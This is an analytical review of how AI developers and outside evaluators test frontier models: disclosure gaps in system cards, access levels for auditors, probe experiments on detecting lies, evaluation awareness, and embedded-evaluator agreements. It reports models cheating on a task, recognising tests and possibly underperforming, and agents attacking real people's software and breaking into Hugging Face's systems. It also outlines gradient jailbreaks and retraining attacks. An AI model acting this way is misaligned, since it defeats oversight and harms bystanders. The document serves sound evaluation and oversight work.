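Reputation also has limits, because it works only when someone notices a failure and can trace it to the company. Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers can judge the safety of complex AI systems, which they would need to do to reward the safer ones. The Amazon researchers' finding got the US government's attention, but a run of bad medical answers in a language that few journalists or company staff can read might go unnoticed for a long time.

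Competition can weaken the incentive further if being first to market is worth more than the harm a rushed test would let through. Askell and colleagues admit that being first may not be worth that much. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and sometimes do better. In such a market, a developer loses little by taking another month to test.

Outside testing does not automatically correct the weight given to each group. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares assessors who depend on a developer's money with Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it. An outside tester with its own funding can still neglect group B if its staff speak group A's language or its donors care mostly about other risks. The tester helps group B only if it gives that group more weight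 than the developer does and the developer acts on its findings.

Developer-run testing can serve everyone well when the people at risk are customers who would notice a failure and leave, or when the fix reaches all groups. The case for outside testers is strongest for bystanders and for groups that bring in little money, especially when the failures that affect them are hard to see. Separate scores for each group before and after a fix would help show which of these situations applies to a particular safeguard.

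## How well do developers' own reports support their safety claims?

People outside a company mostly have to judge its testing from documents the company writes itself. These include system cards and safety frameworks. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sets out in advance which risks a company will test for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Researchers have graded both kinds of document and found that they leave out much of what an outsider would need to check the claims.

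### Scores that are hard to interpret

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published too little to compare. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately, all three settled disagreements, and the company could then object. All three had helped write the checklist they were applying.

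For 8 of STREAM's 23 criteria, at least one report fully met the criterion on at least one test. For another 8, the best report met it only partly, and no report met the remaining 7 even partly. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

Some of these gaps change what a score seems to mean. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how capable it was in absolute terms. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test the comparison flattered Gemini, because the experts had taken a harder version.)

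The problem in OpenAI's report was the format of one test, the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which helped create the test, recommends asking for every correct answer. On that harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI wasn't being careless. But anyone relying on the report would have thought the new model was no better at virology than the old one.

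None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of how testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. I think the last omission matters most, because a developer that never specifies in advance which results would be worrying can call almost any result reassuring. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how it would combine them to reach an overall verdict.

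### Promises that are hard to break

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process.

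Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious for a young industry. It is fairer to compare companies with what the industry already does. A framework that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would get 51%, nearly three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices combined would score 75% and the median company scores 20%.

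Many of the promises are too vague for anyone to show that a company broke them. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protections, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a similar clause. These clauses are an example of the weakest-link problem, since one careless developer gives the others a reason to lower their own safeguards.

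Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. A careful company with a short document would score badly, and a high-scoring company can still ignore its promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite its commitment to share evaluation results. Rankings also depend on what the assessor counts. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, which had helped G42, the third-ranked company, write its framework.

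### What improved in 2026

That study covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the new policy puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This lets Anthropic use more of its evidence but makes the conclusion harder to disprove.

Under the new policy, Anthropic also regularly reports on the risk from all its models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes what changed in the policy since the previous report, including the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. This is an improvement because, as Stelling and colleagues had pointed out, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened promise without a record of changes and the reasons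 for them.

System cards have improved too. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives the average human expert's score on the virology test (0.22, compared with 0.58 for the model), the scoring guide its experts used, and which version of the model took which test. It also discloses that it changed how it runs the virology test. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 under the old set-up (0.59 to 0.56) but lower under the new one (0.55 to 0.59). All four model scores are far above the human average, so the change doesn't affect the safety conclusion, but it shows that a difference of a few points between two models can mean little.

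Other developers have filled different gaps. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model built for programming, includes prompts used in its chemical and biological evaluations. OpenAI (2026) keeps a log of changes to the GPT-6 Astra card, and in September it added results from updated versions of its alignment tests.

Fuller reporting doesn't guarantee better testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting test results, warns that developers may use complete documentation as evidence of rigorous testing. Reviewers still dispute conclusions in detailed cards. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of that model's card, says OpenAI wasn't justified in claiming that the model cannot hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

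### One claim, from test to conclusion

Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not cross a threshold called CB-2. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to replace one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. The conclusion covers only novel weapons, because Anthropic already treats the model as able to help people with basic training make known ones.

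The first evidence came from experts who worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios. They generally used an earlier version without refusals, and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. None of the experts gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0.

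The panel's ratings are weaker evidence than they sound because the panel was small. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, estimates that it may have had fewer than ten experts. If ten randomly chosen experts all give a rating below 4, up to 26% of all such experts might still give a 4, at the usual 95% confidence level. With three chemists, that figure rises to 63%.

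The results of a planning exercise were more worrying. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The biologists were plant disease specialists in two teams and general microbiologists in three. The specialist teams did slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have done the task without the model. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. The result still falls short of CB-2, because the specialists were not necessarily world leaders and the teams produced a plan for protecting crops, not a working weapon.

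Anthropic also ran two automated tests on the final model. In one, the model had to design RNA sequences, and Anthropic compared it with 57 skilled people who had taken the same test since 2018. The people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. According to the outside review, the people had an estimated 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and the model could probably have done better with a larger budget.

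Anthropic's conclusion rests on the weaknesses that testers saw: few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, badly calibrated technical advice, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Some of the model's figures for yields and doses were guesses. But Anthropic concedes that these problems may be more pronounced in the version the experts tested, which does not refuse requests. So some of the evidence that the model is safe may come from a flaw in the test version.

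| Step | What an outsider cannot check |
|---|---|
| Choice of model version | Whether the earlier version was as capable as the final one |
| Expert ratings | What the experts asked and how the model answered |
| Planning exercise | The teams' plans and how the graders marked each one |
| RNA design test | How well the model would do with a larger budget |
| Conclusion | How Anthropic weighed the planning exercise against the experts' ratings |

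The outside review still agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross the threshold. Its main criticism is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the non-public evidence on this risk, although it let outsiders test an advance version of the model for some other risks. If the judgment about the threshold is wrong, the consequences would be smaller because Anthropic restricted access to the model's advanced biology skills anyway.

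### Which users the reports cover

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's safeguards as built to deliver the models safely "around the world". Supporting that claim would require safety results for different languages and countries.

Anthropic acknowledges in the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card that the model's output quality varies by language. The card reports multilingual performance on two benchmarks, but in the chapter on capabilities. The chapter on safeguards is organised by type of harm, such as self-harm, disordered eating and election integrity, and none of its headings mentions a language or region. Some of those tests may use several languages, but the executive summary describes the safety results for all users together, so a weakness in one language wouldn't be visible there.

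The summary does show that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, because the service adds safety instructions to each conversation. People who use the model through another company's app may not get those instructions, so the better results don't necessarily apply to them.

Developers' reporting on child safety is also uneven. OpenAI now reports its under-18 tests and Anthropic's card has a section on child safety, but developers report much less about image and video generators. *Position* (2026) checked the documentation of 14 popular generators and found dedicated sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material only for OpenAI's Sora models. The other companies may have safeguards they didn't describe.

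Reporting standards do little to close these gaps. STREAM's checklist has no item on languages or groups of users, so a developer could meet every criterion by testing only in English. *Evaluation Cards* acknowledges that its idea of a complete evaluation comes from research that overrepresents English.

### When a company's own tests stop a release

There is good evidence that in-house testing can work against a company's immediate commercial interest. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release, after internal alignment tests. In August, it had concluded that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities and made that conclusion public within a day. Anthropic also publishes unwelcome results. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by the model's own conduct from "very low" to "low", and reported that the model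 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors.

The GPT-6.1 Astra decision also shows a bias in the public record. Developers usually publish system cards when they release models, so the cards mostly describe models that the company judged safe enough. Someone who reads only the cards will see few cases where a test stopped a release, and may conclude that tests never stop one. They also won't learn what a failing result looks like. If OpenAI published the full results for GPT-6.1 Astra next to those for the models it did release, readers could see what evidence would lead a developer to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues could not find such evidence in any of the 2025 reports.

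## How much access do outside evaluators need?

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a model may find dangerous answers, but can't show that none remain. Deeper access supports stronger conclusions, but it also increases the harm a leak could do to the developer. How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question. Prompts are often enough to learn whether a model protects one group of users less well than another, provided the evaluator can send many of them.

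### What each kind of access reveals

Researchers usually describe three levels of access to a model. **Black-box access** lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs. **White-box access** adds the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (how a small change to the input or the weights would change the result). **Grey-box access** covers everything in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each possible next word.

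*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer could offer at each level of access. The table summarises the main options and how documents and staff can help.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts, sometimes to a version without refusals or with the filters off | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks, and abilities that refusals would hide |
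| Grey-box | See word probabilities and some activations, and retrain the model on chosen data | More exact estimates of how the model tends to behave, and abilities that safety training only covered up |
| White-box | See and change any internal state, and use gradients to search for attacks | Triggers that no person would think to type, and internal signs of deception |
| Documents and staff | Read training details and internal results, and ask how to run the model well | Flaws in data or method, and risks that the company's own tests missed |

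Researchers define grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) count retraining as white-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, while Charnock and colleagues count ordinary retraining as grey-box. An evaluator who writes only "we had grey-box access" therefore tells readers very little.

Earlier versions of a model are useful too. An evaluator can compare versions from before and after a fix to check whether it solved the problem or only changed the answers to the developer's test questions. If the developer keeps an old version available, other people can repeat the test.

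Documents can help an evaluator decide where to look. If the people who rated answers during training came from a narrow group, the model may have picked up that group's biases. The fullest disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe includes the share of training data in each language, which would help an evaluator guess which languages have weaker safeguards. At the other extreme, OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

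The developer's staff know how to get the best out of a model, and an evaluator without their advice can underestimate it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better on long hacking exercises when the software around it condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available to the model. OpenAI now shares this kind of guidance with evaluators.

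This access doesn't help much unless evaluators have enough time to use it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests but can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer describe the version it releases.

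### The case against relying on prompts

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. At the time, as far as the public knew, voluntary outside audits of the leading closed models had given auditors little more than black-box access.

One argument for internal access is that it gives better evidence that a model lacks a flaw. For example, an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics can use prompts only to collect examples in which it did not. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If no classifier can do this, the model probably doesn't keep the information it would need to pander, although a classifier can also fail because it is a poor one.

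With gradients, an attacker can see which changes to a prompt will bring a harmful answer closer, so the search needs far less guesswork. It often produces strings that look like gibberish, which a human tester would never try. Several of the most effective early attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, came from people who had first built them on open models. Testers can find a different kind of weakness by retraining a model. A small number of harmful examples can undo most of its safety training, which shows that the dangerous ability was still there.

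Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the necessary minimum. It works on any model design, exposes fewer secrets, and produces results that reflect how the system actually behaves. This is consistent with Casper and colleagues' position, because the minimum can still be too little for some audits. It leaves open which audits need more access, and how much more.

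Experiments have had mixed results on whether deeper access helps. In one auditing game, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered an objective that researchers had hidden in the model, while a team with ordinary access did not. In another experiment, white-box detectors of deception were only slightly better than black-box ones.

### What access, data and compute can buy

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later measured this directly by replacing the human auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor may see and gives a verdict. They varied three resources: access, data and compute. Access started with the model's output, moved to its raw scores or word probabilities, and then added its hidden layers one by one, starting nearest the output. Data was the number of queries, and compute was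 the number of parameters in the probe. They ran every combination 64 times.

| | Fairness gaps | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
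| Most useful resource | Data and compute | Access | Access, mainly to one layer |

The probe estimated a classifier's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. Extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Extra access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

An auditor can estimate the gap without looking inside the model, because the gap is the difference between the model's average outputs for two groups, and the auditor can already see the outputs. If the auditor splits *n* queries equally between the groups and compares the averages, the standard error is about 2σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of the outputs. Four times as many queries halve the error.

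Outside evaluators can also measure uneven protection without access to a model's weights. Suppose a model answers 2% of one group's risky requests unsafely and 20% of another's. An evaluator who sent 100 requests for each group would estimate that gap of 18 percentage points with a standard error of about 4 points. The evaluator would need suitable requests and people able to grade the answers.

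In the second task, the developer manipulates answers by returning the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Goyal and colleagues made this hard to spot by choosing a nearby input that flipped the answer but left the model about equally confident. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

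A probe given only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, plausibly because it kept input details that later layers lost. More queries helped up to about 100, and a bigger probe rarely helped.

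The last task was to detect lies. Each language model had instructions to deceive in some conversations and to answer truthfully in others. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

The first hidden layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer by 0.01 or less. Probes given only the text of the reply scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and full access added 0.21 for Mistral but 0.08 for Gemma. A rule based on tests of Gemma would have given an auditor of Mistral too little access.

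### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues present these results as **level curves**. A level curve joins all the combinations of resources that give the same audit quality, as a contour line on a map joins points at the same height. Where the curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. Where it runs parallel to an axis, more of the resource on that axis doesn't improve the audit.

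In the lie task, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers reached an AUROC of 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer reached 0.92, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. An auditor with both the 3,000 transcripts and the hidden layer reached 0.98. For Mistral, however, more data could make up for the missing layers.

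This gives auditors and companies something to negotiate over. A company that refuses to show its model's activations could offer free queries instead. That would be a good trade for a fairness audit but not for detecting manipulated answers, because an auditor who sees only the final predictions learns nothing from more of them.

### From small classifiers to frontier models

In two of the three tasks, the models were classifiers with five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters. The largest fairness probe was more than 200 times the size of the model it examined, and nobody could build a probe that large relative to a frontier model. The fairness result should still apply reasonably well to frontier models, because it follows from the definition of a fairness gap. The manipulation result is less certain to apply, because it depends on which details each layer of a very small network preserves.

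The lie task used real language models, but its results carried over poorly to other kinds of lies. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on new kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful intent, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind it fell to about 0.5 on both Llama and Mistral. More training data often made performance on the new kinds worse. The probes may have partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie, which would be absent if a model deceived people without being told to.

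The study also uses "compute" in a narrower sense than most frontier testing does. A bigger probe added at most 0.035 in the lie task with 3,000 transcripts, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities use their compute to run the model itself. In AISI's hacking exercises, according to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the scores were still rising. The study didn't cover capability tests, jailbreaks or retraining, so it offers little evidence about how much access those need. Its contour plots also show the best of the 64 runs, which a real auditor couldn't identify without knowing the right answers.

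### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators also want more than outputs because a model may be able to recognise when it is being tested, an ability called **evaluation awareness**. A model that behaves well only when tested can give the same answers during a test as a safe model, so more prompts of the same kind won't tell them apart.

AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports this alongside other signs that oversight is getting harder. The figure does not measure how often this changed the model's behaviour.

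Anthropic used white-box tools to look for changes in behavior caused by awareness of a test. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the internal readouts linked this awareness to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic barely estimated whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. An outside evaluator with permission to change activations could investigate this by weakening the internal signal of test awareness and rerunning the test.

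Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, the general-use counterpart of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. It cheated in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a few days' work on one task, which the author calls very tentative.

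OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite bias in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the evaluation moved scores substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect objective moved them substantially in the other. To correct a score, an evaluator therefore has to know what the model inferred the test was measuring.

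The model's written reasoning can provide some of this. When Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions, the model kept answering correctly, so it passed judging by its answers alone. But its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the control condition, which makes the pass less reassuring. Written reasoning may become less useful, because AISI finds that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Evaluators who rely on it today may later need access to activations.

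Bad results remain stronger evidence than good ones when a model may believe the test is a simulation. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the test, though its reasoning often described them as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the behaviour and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said this would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the setting a simulation.

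Good results are harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing the test. More prompts alone are unlikely to settle that disagreement.

*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Outsiders can at least look for it in the activations of open-weight models without asking the developer for access.

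### Why developers limit access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the fullest account of what can go wrong. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts from developers, evaluators, government and elsewhere.

**Theft** is the simplest risk. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. **Copying** is possible even without the weights, through distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. **Trade secrets** can leak through grey-box access, because word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work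 for several companies may also carry know-how between them. **Privacy** is also at risk, because training data can contain personal information that even ordinary queries sometimes extract.

Outside evaluators can also cause accidents. In the July incident, AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Before resuming most of the work, it tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

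These concerns justify controlling access, but they are weaker reasons to refuse it. Ordinary paying customers can attempt distillation, so keeping evaluators out does little to prevent it. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaking know-how than auditors do, because AI developers regularly hire from one another.

An evaluator can also study a model's weights without holding a copy. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which the evaluator sends programs to the developer's servers, which run them on the model and return the results. The evaluator could first develop the programs on a mock model. It is hard to decide which results are safe to return, because some combinations of weights and activations would let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process that lets the developer object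 to a particular request and someone else settle the dispute.

Another solution is to bring evaluators to the company, as in the agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors in November 2026. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit facilities in person. AI companies could also borrow legal tools from financial auditing, such as confidentiality clauses, written terms of engagement and laws against conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an evaluator opens. These measures take staff time, which is scarce just before a launch, so they suggest that each company appoint one person to coordinate the work.

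### Minimum conditions and uninvited testers

The rules on access are still vague. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. AEF-1, a standard published by Stosz and colleagues in 2025, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that one of these conditions is enough technical access to assess the characteristic the evaluator is testing.

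The evidence from Goyal and colleagues supports matching the level of access to the audit's question better than it supports a single level for every audit. But Charnock and colleagues object that neither document explains when an evaluator needs which method, so a developer and an evaluator can both cite the standard and still disagree. They propose three levels: black-box access with basic information for a minor update, grey-box access for a large jump in capability, and white-box access for a model whose release depends on the result. Goyal and colleagues would also have rules specify data and compute, because otherwise a developer could grant generous access but allow too few queries to use it.

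All these arrangements are for invited evaluators. Researchers who test a public model without an invitation may break the company's terms of use just by writing jailbreaks, and they risk losing their accounts or being sued. In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a **safe harbour**, under which developers would promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research or suspend accounts because of it.

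A safe harbour would help most with questions that evaluators can answer from a released model's outputs. For example, a team that speaks a language the developer hardly tested could measure how often the safeguards fail in that language and publish the result without the company's permission, as long as the team could afford the queries. A safe harbour would not let anyone see inside a model or test it before release. Evaluators could also still face product filters that hide what the model is capable of, and limits on the number of requests that make a sample too small to prove much.

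## What can evaluators working inside the companies see and publish?

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices, with access to internal systems that other outsiders never see. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to such arrangements since October 2026. The evaluators can see far more than they can publish, because the company can remove confidential material from their reports. They can usually tell readers when the removals have weakened a report.

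### From the Hugging Face breach to the first agreements

Embedding evaluators gained support after AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. Apollo Research pointed out in September that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose long before OpenAI had a model ready to release. Apollo also argues that some of the worst risks come from a company's own use of its models. For example, a misaligned model could tamper with the training of its successor. Whether anyone noticed would depend on the company's monitoring and on how staff responded to warnings, neither of which an evaluator can examine by prompting a model.

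Three researchers had six days for the outside investigation of the breach, which covered seven agreed questions. That may be enough to reconstruct one incident, but it leaves little time to look for similar ones that nobody has noticed. METR had published a proposal on 28 July for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents, including what access they might need and how to share the findings. Its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the breach on 30 September.

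In the same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full before attacking it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

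Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On that description, a company could comply while giving evaluators much less access than Amodei and Altman had promised. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI is doing this, because its November announcement cited the accord but not Altman's pledge.

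METR's team was the first to start working on site. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

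OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

There is little public evidence that other developers have done the same. Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have taken part in pilot risk assessments with METR, but these don't necessarily involve evaluators working inside the company.

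### What the agreements allow

METR (2026) describes the kind of arrangement that embedding is meant to improve on. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR had ten business days of access to the model, including its visible reasoning, through its programming interface. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one staff member. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

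The newer agreements let evaluators see more and give them more control over what they write. The table compares the three agreements with the clearest terms. Apollo Research's terms come from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements that Mowshowitz quotes. Transluce's terms come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
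|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests; past transcripts |
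| **Team and contact with staff** | Six people in Anthropic's offices | Six people, who can talk freely only with pre-approved employees | On-site staff whom OpenAI has to approve |
| **Payment** | None, but METR accepts free use of models | OpenAI's general policy is to offer assessors payment | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment |
| **Redaction** | Preset categories of sensitive information, as judged by Anthropic | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
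| **Right to publish** | Yes, with no company veto | Two reports, with limits on what employees say | Yes, except results about internal-only models |
| **Right to disclose limits** | Yes, as METR did in its November reports | Yes, including the effect of redactions | Yes, including which requests for access OpenAI refused |

METR's work at OpenAI starts with the company's largest reinforcement learning training run so far, in which a model learns by being rewarded for success. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and will have access to checkpoints, records of what the model did, and monitoring data. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of the monitors themselves.

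Goodfire's main task, by contrast, is to help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but the arrangement gives the public less reason to treat Goodfire as an independent check. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

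### What the public learns after redaction

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows what evaluators can achieve with deep access and how much redaction can remove from what they publish. METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and published two documents about it on 5 November.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company with full control over the text would have had an obvious reason to remove that disagreement.

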